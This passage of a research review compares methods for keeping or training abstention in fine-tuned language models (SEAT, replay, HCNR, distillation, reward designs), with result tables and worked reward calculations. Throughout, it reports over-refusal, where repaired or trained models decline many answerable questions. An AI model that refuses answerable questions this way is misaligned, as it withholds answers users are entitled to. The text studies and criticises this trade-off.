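The most direct test would apply Shi and colleagues' probes to Shen and colleagues' models: the original Llama3-8B-Instruct, the copy fully fine-tuned on contracts and the LoRA copy. The questions would need matched wording, so that a classifier using only the words would score close to 0.5. Wagner's test could be a starting point because it uses the same sentences for real and invented countries. A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on that test in a 2-billion-parameter model.

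A second set should contain real facts, some that each model knows and some that it doesn't. Researchers should tell these apart by sampling many answers, as Gekhman and colleagues did. They would have to repeat the sorting after fine-tuning, because training can change what a model knows. They could then compare two probes at every layer, testing both on subjects that neither probe was trained on.

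| Probe from the original model | New probe trained on the fine-tuned model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The signal is intact and the model fails to act on it |
| Fails | Works | The signal remains in a different form |
| Fails | Fails | The signal is gone, or too complex for a linear probe |

If the original probe worked, the researchers would still need to check that the signal can affect behaviour. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering seven models of up to 7 billion parameters along directions found by hallucination probes corrected none of their errors, but Ferrando and colleagues made a chat model refuse by steering its entity-recognition directions. It would be strong evidence for Shi and colleagues' view if strengthening the surviving signal in the contract model restored refusals on questions whose answers the model doesn't know,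 but not on questions it can answer.

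## Which fine-tuning methods keep or restore abstention?

SEAT has preserved abstention best among the methods researchers have tested directly. Two assistants with 7 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned with SEAT, learned new facts almost perfectly and still abstained on at least 95% of questions about invented things. Methods that repair a model after fine-tuning also raise abstention, but the repaired models refuse many answerable questions too. Several other methods protect a model's knowledge or its ability to follow instructions, but their developers haven't reported whether they protect abstention.

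### How SEAT works

Shen and colleagues designed SEAT (sparse entity-aware tuning) to teach models new facts. The method needs the fine-tuning data and a copy of the original model, but no examples of refusals.

Before training, SEAT picks a random 20% of the model's weights and freezes the rest. Each training step then changes the parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m \odot \nabla L(\theta)$$

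where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the loss, and $m$ is a list with a 1 for each trainable weight and a 0 for each frozen one.

SEAT also makes an altered copy of every training example by replacing the subject's name with a random invented one. A question about one fictional author becomes the same question about another author, who appears nowhere in the data. The model learns the answer to the unaltered question as usual. On the altered copy $\tilde x$, a penalty holds its output close to the original model's:

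$$L = L_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(y\mid\tilde x)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(y\mid\tilde x)\big)\big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Shen and colleagues set the penalty strength $\gamma$ to 1.

The original model usually declines questions about people and companies that were not in its training data, so the penalty in effect gives the new model examples of refusing questions worded like the fine-tuning data. Suppose the original model would start a refusal 95% of the time on an altered question and the new model only 5% of the time. The divergence would be 2.65, counting only the choice between refusing and answering. It would fall to about 0.02 if the new model refused 90% of the time.

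Shen and colleagues tested what each part contributes by training Llama3-8B-Instruct on the fictional contracts with one part or both. Human judges scored the model's abstention on the 187 questions about invented things.

| Training method | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning with the penalty | 63.0% |
| Sparse training alone | 80.6% |
| Both (SEAT) | 95.4% |

In SEAT, sparse training may protect refusals on distant subjects, while the penalty may protect them on questions that closely resemble the training data. With sparse training alone, the model still invented a delivery address in Brussels for a contract outside the training set. With both parts, it replied that it had no information about that contract.

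Which weights are frozen matters little once the penalty is added. Without the penalty, freezing the smallest 80% of weights gave 85.8%, and freezing the 80% most important for abstention gave 90.5%. With the penalty, both gave about 94% to 95%. The 90.5% is probably too high, because Shen and colleagues used the 187 test questions to decide which weights were important.

The reason sparse training works is less clear. Shen and colleagues prove that a sparse step can't move the parameters further than a full step, which limits how far the model's activations can drift. But the proof assumes equal learning rates, and they used a rate twice as high for sparse training in Llama and three times as high in Qwen. If the gradient is spread evenly, the part that falls on a random fifth of the weights has $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45%, of its full length. The limit on drift per step is then about 0.9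 times that of full fine-tuning for Llama and 1.3 times for Qwen, so the proof can't explain SEAT's success in Qwen. Training few parameters isn't enough either, since LoRA does that too and preserved at most 15%.

SEAT's abstention is at least somewhat selective. The models still answered 99.1% of questions about well-known facts correctly. Models trained on the fictional contracts also abstained on 91% to 94% of questions about the fictional authors, and those trained on the authors abstained on 92% to 96% of questions about the contracts. But well-known facts are an easy test of false abstention, because a model could pass it and still refuse obscure questions that it could answer.

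Shen and colleagues tested SEAT only on memorizing facts, so its effect on a model that learns a task is unknown. The penalty also seems poorly suited to questions with missing context. If a question asks for a dog's prednisone dose, changing the dog's name doesn't remove its weight, so the altered copies would give the model no practice at noticing that a necessary detail is missing.

### Replaying refusals during training

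A simpler way to preserve abstention is experience replay, which mixes examples of the old behaviour into the new training data. Shen and colleagues added unfamiliar questions as examples of abstention, at a replay ratio of 1.0. Abstention ranged from 48.7% for Llama trained on the fictional authors to 80.6% for Llama trained on the contracts. These rates were far higher than with ordinary fine-tuning but lower than with SEAT in all six comparisons.

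Replay did much better than elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier behaviour. Shen and colleagues estimated that importance from questions the original model refused, but abstention with EWC still fell below 15%.

The replay results don't include how often the models refused answerable questions, and the Rehearsal results from Shi and colleagues suggest that over-refusal could be a serious problem. Rehearsal also mixes a small portion of "I don't know" examples into the task data. The resulting model refused nearly every question on FalseQA, which gave it an F1 of about 67, and it scored about the same on NEC and RefuNQ. On SelfAware its F1 was 48.5, about what a model would get by refusing everything if a third of the questions were unanswerable.

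The same model still answered 29.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 30.7% for the model trained without Rehearsal. It evidently answered questions like those in its task data and refused nearly everything else. It may have learned to tell the two sources of training data apart, which is easier than estimating whether its answer would be correct. A replay set that also contained ordinary questions with correct answers, in the same style as the refusals, would make that shortcut less useful.

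Repeating the refusals more often may not help. Abstention didn't rise steadily with the weight that Luo and colleagues gave the examples they had selected as influential. Even when they replaced the responses with refusals, the gain in abstention in some models peaked early in training and then faded. A team that uses replay should therefore measure abstention in the finished model.

### Methods that protect known facts

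*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tests two other prevention methods, mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both reduced the 15-point loss of known facts described earlier to about 2 points.

One method trains only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and freezes the feed-forward layers, which are thought to store many of a model's facts. The other is self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on facts it already knew, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy as a teacher. They then trained the model on a mixture of known and unknown facts, with a KL penalty for moving away from the teacher's output.

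| Method | New facts learned | Other known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of standard | About 91% |

Attention-only training suits a team that wants the model to learn a task without learning new facts. With self-distillation, the model can learn the new facts too. EWC, LoRA and other methods that limit weight changes left accuracy on known facts at 78% to 84%, close to the accuracy after standard fine-tuning.

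Both methods also worked on 15,000 examples of ordinary instruction data. Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. Another language model rated the quality of the replies slightly higher with self-distillation than with standard fine-tuning, and slightly lower with attention-only training.

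Kaplan and colleagues report no abstention results for either method, and protecting facts may not be enough to preserve abstention. The attention-only model got 94.6% of the known training questions right, so it had learned to answer in the required format. If learning that format displaces refusals, freezing the feed-forward layers won't prevent that loss. In self-distillation, the teacher had already trained for one pass on only answers, so it may already have lost most of its tendency to abstain before the student learned from it.

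If the original assistant were the teacher, the fine-tuning loss would push the model toward the answer on each new fact, while the penalty would pull it back toward "I don't know". SEAT avoids this conflict by applying its penalty to altered questions, whose answers the model isn't supposed to learn.

### Restoring selected weights

For a model that has already been fine-tuned, Shi and colleagues propose honesty-critical neurons restoration (HCNR), which returns some of the model's weights to their values before fine-tuning. It requires the original weights, 128 examples that teach abstention and 128 examples of the task.

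HCNR starts by estimating how much each neuron, a single unit in a layer, matters for abstention and for the task. It measures importance by the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's weights, which is large when a small change in those weights would alter the loss a lot. From the two importance scores it computes a priority:

$$r = s_{\text{abstain}}\,\ln\frac{s_{\text{abstain}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

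A neuron with scores of 4 for abstention and 1 for the task has a priority of 5.5. If both scores are 4, the priority is 0, because restoring that neuron might damage the task.

The method takes the top half of the neurons in each layer as candidates. It then restores the candidates in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed them most relative to their original size, which resets 20% of the weights.

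HCNR then adjusts the restored weights to compensate for those that fine-tuning changed and HCNR did not restore. Suppose a layer adds the contributions of two weights, and both inputs are 1 on the abstention examples. If fine-tuning raised the task weight by 0.3 and HCNR restored only the other weight, the output is still 0.3 too high. Lowering the restored weight by 0.3 corrects it. HCNR does the equivalent across a whole layer, using second derivatives to calculate which changes bring the layer's output on the abstention examples closer to the original.

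The whole repair took less than four minutes on one graphics processor. Refusal-aware tuning took about nine minutes. DPO took 43 minutes for the HotpotQA model and 24 for the medical one, while ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training in a single loss, took 31 and 17.

### What the repaired models refuse

The next table compares the methods on the HotpotQA version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The F1 scores and the differences in refusal rates are averages over five tests. The refusal rates themselves cover the four tests other than SelfAware and are calculated as before, assuming that half the questions in each test are unanswerable.

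| Method | F1 | Difference, in points | Refusals, unanswerable / answerable | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 52.0 | 31.1 | 37% / 11% | 30.7% |
| Rehearsal | 63.7 | 5.7 | 98% / 93% | 29.2% |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 70.6 | 33.4 | 91% / 62% | 27.1% |
| DPO | 71.5 | 37.4 | 89% / 55% | 29.0% |
| ORPO | 70.3 | 39.9 | 79% / 41% | 29.6% |
| HCNR | 72.8 | 42.6 | 85% / 47% | 30.3% |

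HCNR has the best average F1, the largest difference in refusal rates, and the smallest loss of task accuracy. But it also raises refusals on answerable questions from about 11% to 47%. Some of those refusals may be justified, but a user would notice such a large increase. On FalseQA, the repaired model refuses about 71% of answerable questions, and the difference in refusal rates falls from 23 points before the repair to 18 after it.

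ORPO comes close to HCNR on the average difference and refuses somewhat fewer answerable questions. The choice between them depends on how much the extra time and the small loss of task accuracy matter. Refusal-aware tuning and DPO made the medical model worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The average difference fell from 34.6 points to 23.7 with refusal-aware tuning and 29.6 with DPO, even though each raised F1 by about ten points. ORPO raised the average difference to 44.0 and HCNR raised it to 46.2.

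The evidence that HCNR finds special abstention neurons is weaker than the method's name suggests. When Shi and colleagues restored randomly chosen neurons in the HotpotQA model and kept the adjustment step, the difference reached 36.3 points, almost half of HCNR's gain. When they restored the selected neurons without the adjustment, it reached only 33.1 points. Selecting the neurons and adjusting them both help, but much of the benefit seems to come from fitting the restored weights to the abstention examples.

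*DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, found a similar drawback in models that other researchers had trained to abstain. Their training method, Trust-Align, raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant and from 57.0% to 89.7% in the 7-billion version. But the training mostly made the models more cautious. They attempted only about 43% of answerable questions, while every other configuration in the comparison attempted at least 78.7%.

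Nobody seems to have independently replicated HCNR or SEAT, and nobody has compared the two on the same model. Shi and colleagues do report that HCNR also worked on Qwen and Mistral models and after full fine-tuning.

### Why refusal-aware tuning works in one study and fails in another

Shen and colleagues also tested R-tuning, a form of refusal-aware tuning, and it preserved almost no abstention. The abstention rate was at most 2% in Llama and ranged from 5% to 19% in Qwen. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, refusal-aware tuning raised the refusal rate on unanswerable questions to about 91%.

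The two methods train on different responses. After training on the task, Shi and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 examples that teach it to reply "I don't know". The R-tuning in Shen and colleagues' experiment adds an expression of uncertainty after the answer, so the model can learn to answer first even when a question is unfamiliar. When asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced, the R-tuned Llama model replied "Abraham Accords" and expressed no doubt.

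The starting points and the tests differed too. Shi and colleagues' model still refused some unanswerable questions before the repair, whereas full fine-tuning on new facts had removed abstention entirely in Shen and colleagues' experiment. R-tuning also had to counteract data that the model learned almost word for word. The contrast therefore doesn't show that refusal-aware tuning fails whenever a model learns new facts. Anyone who uses it should replace the answer with a refusal and check for false abstention afterward.

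### The original model as a teacher

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a way to repair a fine-tuned model without refusal examples. The company trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher. The fine-tuned model replied to general chat prompts, the original model scored every token, and training made the fine-tuned model less likely to produce tokens to which the original assigned low probability. The method is called "on-policy" because the fine-tuned model learns from its own replies.

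| Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered most of the lost instruction following and kept the new knowledge. Replay alone, which mixed chat replies written by Qwen3-8B itself with the documents, did not preserve the original 85% instruction-following score in any mixture. LoRA did not preserve it either.

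Thinking Machines didn't measure abstention. The chat prompts came from the Tülu 3 collection, which includes requests that a model should decline, so the method may restore some of it. How much probably depends on how many refusals the fine-tuned model still produces. In the simplified model from earlier sections, let $t$ be the probability that the original model refuses a question and $q$ the probability that the fine-tuned model does. On-policy distillation here minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which takes its average over the student's replies, while SEAT's penalty uses the forward divergence, an average over the original model's. The push toward refusing is

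$$\text{reverse: } q(1-q)\ln\frac{t(1-q)}{(1-t)\,q}, \qquad \text{forward: } t-q$$

If the original model refuses 95% of the time and the fine-tuned model 30%, the two pushes are similar, at 0.80 for on-policy distillation and 0.65 for the other method. If the fine-tuned model refuses only once in a thousand tries, they are 0.01 and 0.95. On-policy distillation could therefore work well on a model that still refuses sometimes, such as Shi and colleagues' HotpotQA model, but very slowly on one that has stopped refusing altogether. A short round of supervised training on refusals beforehand might help.

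*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of the recipe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it restored only part of the performance lost to fine-tuning on six general benchmarks. The paper's own method, tested alongside it, prevents the loss instead of repairing it. The teacher is the same model with a worked example of the correct response in its prompt. The student sees only the question and learns to match the teacher's output. With this method, the model learned science, tool-use and medical tasks without a significant drop on the general benchmarks, but training used about 2.5 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because a small model is poor at using the example.

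A teacher model that has seen the answer may be a poor guide to abstention, because it has no uncertainty to express. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that Shenfeld and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on science questions from 89.7% to 97.2%, and its accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%. The gap narrowed, but the model was still overconfident by 48 points. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence in the training target with the share of the student's own attempts that were right, average confidence dropped to 38.2%, about 12 points below accuracy, so the model became somewhat underconfident.

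*RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also shows the teacher the answer, but uses the original assistant as the teacher. Across three small models and five domains, it scored 10.2% higher than ordinary fine-tuning on a test of instruction following, but this was only a partial recovery. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) tests self-distillation over a series of tasks and calls it a "powerful yet fragile" training signal, partly because the teacher's unwanted habits accumulate. The original model, without access to the answer, looks like the safer teacher for abstention because it can still refuse questions that the fine-tuned model has started to guess at.

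## Can a model be trained to abstain at the right times?

Replay, SEAT and HCNR all aim to keep or recover the abstention a model had before narrow fine-tuning. But ordinary assistants also guess at many questions they can't answer and refuse some they could, so several groups have tried to train models to abstain better. Reinforcement learning that penalises wrong answers can help a model judge better when to abstain. Training on questions relabelled "I don't know" works less well, because the model often starts refusing questions it could have answered, especially on new subjects. Most of this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

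### How confident a model should be before it answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns $u$ and a wrong answer costs $c$. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, it earns $p-(1-p)c$ points on average. The model should answer only if

$$p-(1-p)\,c > u, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{u+c}{1+c}$$

A right-or-wrong grader sets $u$ and $c$ to 0, so the threshold is 0. Kalai and colleagues propose setting $u=0$ and $c=t/(1-t)$, which makes the threshold equal to the confidence target $t$. With a target of 0.75, answering scores an average of 0.2 points at 80% confidence, 0 at 75% and −0.2 at 70%.

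*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) turned this rule into a training reward. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 50%. The model was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every reply in a group is either an abstention or a wrong answer, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. The three-valued reward scores the abstentions higher, so GRPO reinforces them.

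In the simplified model from earlier sections, where the model refuses with probability $q$, the push toward refusing is now

$$q(1-q)(1-2p)$$

In the earlier example, the model refuses the unfamiliar question 80% of the time and would get it right 5% of the time if it answered. It refuses the familiar question 5% of the time and would get it right 70% of the time if it answered. The push is now 0.144 toward refusing the unfamiliar question and 0.019 toward answering the familiar one, whereas under the right-or-wrong reward both pushes were toward answering.

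Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstaining, or taking half a point away. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions with search results supplied. The thresholds and the shares of right answers are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
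| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the rule predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives an abstention 0. If an abstention were worth half a point in the final score, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much an error harms the people who use the model.

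The three-valued reward seems to have made the model better at choosing when to abstain, as well as more willing to do so. The same model trained with a right-or-wrong reward almost never abstained, and got 60.3% of the questions right and 39.5% wrong. With the three-valued reward, it gave about half as many wrong answers but only 6% fewer right ones. Abstaining at random would have reduced both by the same proportion.

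In another variant, Wei and colleagues gave a full point for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all of 256 attempts before training. With this extra information, right answers minus wrong ones, averaged over four tests, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the information went out of date as the model learned to answer some of those questions during training.

### How relabelling causes needless refusals

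Refusal-aware tuning depends entirely on labels of this kind. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that it lowered accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. In principle, the model should lose no right answers, because the tuning relabels only the questions that the original model got wrong.

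Zhu and colleagues give two reasons. The first, which they call static conflict, is that very similar questions can get opposite labels. In their example, a model is asked which city an airport is in, and it answers "Chicago" for both Chicago O'Hare International Airport and Chicago Rockford International Airport. That is right for O'Hare but wrong for Rockford, so the O'Hare question keeps its answer as the training label and the Rockford question is labeled "I don't know". The model represents the two questions almost identically, so training pulls it in opposite directions.

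A constructed example shows how this produces needless refusals. Suppose a model can't tell 100 questions apart, and it originally answered 40 of them correctly. Training loss is lowest when the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 60% on all of them. If it always gives its most likely reply, it will refuse all 100, including the 40 it could answer. It could refuse them all even if it knew 55 of the answers. "I don't know" would then get a probability of 45%, which is still the most likely reply if the model splits the other 55% between two answers at 35% and 20%.

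The second reason, dynamic conflict, is that the model's knowledge changes during training while the labels stay fixed. For example, when asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United", a model first answers one. Partway through training it gives the right answer, three, but it is still trained to say "I don't know". Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions it already knew well. The probability it gave the right option rose for 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 0.5. This figure probably overstates the problem, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 wouldn't make the answer right.

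Their remedy, CRaFT, filters the training data. It keeps answers to questions the model gets right with high certainty, and attaches refusals to questions it gets wrong with low certainty. It also removes questions on which the model improved during a trial training run. The filter should reduce both conflicts. But a model can be certain and wrong, and CRaFT leaves such errors out of the refusal examples, so the model probably gets little training in refusing the questions where it is most likely to mislead someone.

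An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use the model's activations to choose training examples. They train a probe to predict from the activations whether the model will answer a question correctly. The probe divides the activations with a flat boundary, and questions close to it are ambiguous. They keep the quarter of the training questions farthest from the boundary and use the probe's predictions to choose which ones to label "I don't know".

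They compared this method with R-Tuning, the basic form of refusal-aware tuning. Their score combines how well the model answers questions it originally got right with how well it abstains on those it got wrong. The scores below use activations from just before the model starts its answer.

| Test | Llama3-8B-Instruct: R-Tuning → filtered | Qwen3-8B: R-Tuning → filtered |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used in training) | 74.4 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 77.6 |
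| Natural Questions | 58.7 → 64.0 | 58.7 → 61.6 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 63.5 → 68.3 | 59.3 → 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 → 30.7 | 21.0 → 21.7 |

The filter helped on every test, but the gains were modest, particularly for Qwen. Much of Llama's gain on SciQ came from answering known questions, where its F1 score rose from 69.9 to 81.9. Qwen's corresponding score fell from 86.5 to 81.8, so removing ambiguous examples doesn't always reduce false abstention.

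An and colleagues describe other researchers who add a special "I don't know" token to the model's vocabulary and train the model to shift probability onto it when uncertain. Sato and colleagues' model, which abstained in 93.4% of cases with missing evidence, used a marker of this kind. A deployer can read the token's probability directly and choose a cut-off. This only helps if the probability is higher on questions the model would get wrong, so the model still needs a good training signal.

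### Rewarding honest confidence

A three-valued reward builds a single threshold for abstaining into the model. A hospital and a quiz app would need different thresholds, and changing the threshold would mean retraining. A more flexible approach is to train the model to answer every question and state how likely the answer is to be right, so that each deployer can set its own threshold later.

The reward must then favor honest statements of confidence. The most obvious penalty, the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), doesn't do this. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.48, but stating 100% gives only 0.40, so the model should exaggerate. The Brier score squares the distance, which lowers the average penalty for stating 60% to 0.24 and leaves the penalty for stating 100% at 0.40.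 It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability always gives the best average score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a right answer. With $a=1$ for a right answer, $a=0$ for a wrong one and $q$ now standing for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = a-(q-a)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out to

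$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is 0 only when the stated confidence equals $p$, so the model scores best by stating $p$ as its confidence. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, earns 0.36 on average.

The reward for a right answer is necessary because without it, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0%. Even with this reward, some proper scoring rules can still favor a deliberately wrong answer. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.6 − 0.673, or about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues show that any proper rule avoids this problem if its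 penalties have a suitable upper limit.

The researchers trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of factual, science and mathematics questions.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
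|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

The Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy. With an ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence was no higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so it was useless for deciding when to abstain. With the penalty, abstaining below a confidence cut-off would help somewhat, though an AUROC of 0.69 is far from perfect separation of right and wrong answers. On the other tests, stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 points.

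The improvement came mostly from the reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 points to 34. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also having the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) trains a model to label its answers "sure" or "unsure", and counts "unsure" as an abstention even though the model still gives an answer. During training, the model answers each question ten times, and a second model groups answers with the same meaning. The model earns a point for saying "sure" if its answer belongs to a group of five or more, or "unsure" if the group is smaller. A separate reward for right answers discourages the model from becoming consistent by repeating the same wrong answer. However, nothing directly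 penalizes it for saying "sure" about a wrong answer it gives consistently, so this method may do little to reduce confident errors.

### Better judgement or more caution

*DeclineCraft* gives the strongest reason to doubt that training for abstention improves judgement. It tests models on questions about the game Minecraft, which come with retrieved documents. One method it tests, Trust-Align, uses preference training to make a model answer only from the documents and abstain when they lack the answer. This training made a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model abstain correctly far more often, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions.

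The trained models tended to decline harder questions, but they also declined many that the original models answered correctly. *DeclineCraft* reports that the original Qwen model scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that the trained model declined, and 49.1% on all 700 answerable questions. That implies about 57% on the 305 questions that the trained model attempted. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the corresponding scores were 52.4% on the declined questions and about 65% on the attempted ones.

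A mismatch between the test and the training can explain only a small part of the problem. *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge, but Trust-Align trains the model to ignore that knowledge. The retrieved documents included the passage behind the question for 91% of answerable questions, so the model declined at least 47% of all answerable questions even though it had that passage.

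A second reply is that a better reward can keep false abstention down. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct first on written examples of answering and abstaining, then by reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable question | (impossible) | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the reply also identifies what is missing |

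On the paper's own test, the refusal rate rose from 9.4% to 68.1% for unanswerable questions, but only from 18.8% to 20.4% for answerable ones. The model correctly identified what was missing in 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. Being told what is missing would help someone who forgot to mention the dog's weight more than a plain refusal would.

When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for needless abstention, refusals of unanswerable questions rose to 82.4%, but refusals of answerable ones jumped to 36.2%. An example shows how the penalty changes the incentive to abstain. Suppose a model thinks a question has probability $s$ of being unanswerable, and would get it right half the time if it is answerable. Assuming the model can say what is missing, abstaining earns $s-(1-s)$ on average and answering earns $0.5(1-s)$, so it should abstain when $s$ is above 60%. Without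 the penalty, the threshold falls to 33%.

These rewards are unsuitable for questions whose answers the model doesn't know. On an answerable question, a wrong guess carries no penalty and "I don't know" loses a point, so a model that recognises a question as answerable should always guess. *Abstain-R1* therefore teaches a model to notice missing information and false premises, but if anything discourages it from admitting that it doesn't know a fact.

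Prompting can produce most of the extra abstention without training. Showing the original model five examples, one of them unanswerable, raised its refusal rate to 59.2% on unanswerable questions and 23.2% on answerable ones. The trained model refused more of the unanswerable questions and fewer of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on answerable questions was 57.2%, compared with 50.4% for the prompted model.

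*DeclineCraft* found the same with its own questions. The trained model correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable ones when given the prompt template from its training. The original Qwen model abstained on 75.7% with that template and on 35.7% with the benchmark's usual prompt. The template therefore accounts for 40 of the 52 percentage points gained.

The remaining 12 points do look like better judgement, because the share of answerable questions attempted fell by only 2.8 points, from 75.9% to 73.1%. *DeclineCraft* concludes that training moves models along the usual trade-off between attempting questions and abstaining, without improving it. It bases this on comparing the trained models with 27 others, many of them far larger. A 3-billion-parameter model that nearly matches the best trade-off among those has arguably become better at choosing when to abstain.

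### Does the skill carry over to new subjects?

An and Xu trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on fill-in-the-blank facts from the Pararel dataset, then tested it on three other question sets. The table below gives estimates, based on their published scores, of how many questions each trained model refused. The first figure in each cell is for questions the original model got right, and the second is for questions it got wrong.

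| Test | R-Tuning | An and Xu's confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pararel (used in training) | 15% / 75% | (cannot be estimated) |
| TriviaQA | 50% / 75% | 5% / 50% |
| Natural Questions | 55% / 75% | 35% / 70% |
| SciQ | 70% / 80% | 15% / 45% |

These estimates assume that the trained models rarely got questions right that the original had missed. If they did so more often, the true refusal rates are somewhat higher. (On Pararel, the confidence reward raised accuracy well above the original model's, so the assumption fails there.)

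R-Tuning worked well on the kind of question the model was trained on. On new subjects, the model still refused most of the questions that the original model got wrong, but it also refused half or more of those the original got right. On SciQ, its refusals barely depended on whether the original had answered correctly. With the confidence reward, the refusal rate on every new test was 30 to 45 points higher for questions the original got wrong than for those it got right.

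Some of this advantage probably comes from reinforcement learning itself. An and Xu trained two other versions of Llama on the same data, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. The data labelled a question as unknown if the model's sampled answers disagreed too much. The supervised version had a slightly higher combined score on Pararel (76.6 compared with 73.9), but a much lower one on TriviaQA (47.7 compared with 65.0) and SciQ (31.0 compared with 57.0). Supervised training teaches a model to reproduce a fixed reply to each question, which may tie abstention more closely to the wording and subject of the training data.

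The effect of the three-valued reward also carried over beyond CRAG, the only dataset Wei and colleagues trained on, though the tradeoff varied. The next table compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with the right-or-wrong reward and with the three-valued reward, when search results are supplied.

| Test | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
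| CRAG (used in training) | 60.3% → 56.6% | 39.5% → 19.4% | 6% | 51% |
| Natural Questions | 59.5% → 53.7% | 40.5% → 24.9% | 10% | 39% |
| HotpotQA | 62.9% → 52.3% | 37.0% → 14.9% | 17% | 60% |
| MuSiQue | 26.1% → 15.0% | 73.7% → 15.9% | 43% | 78% |

The last two columns are shares of the right-or-wrong model's answers. On MuSiQue, which has difficult questions that combine several facts, the model lost more than two fifths of its right answers while avoiding just over three quarters of its wrong ones. This was still better than abstaining at random, but a user would notice the missing right answers.

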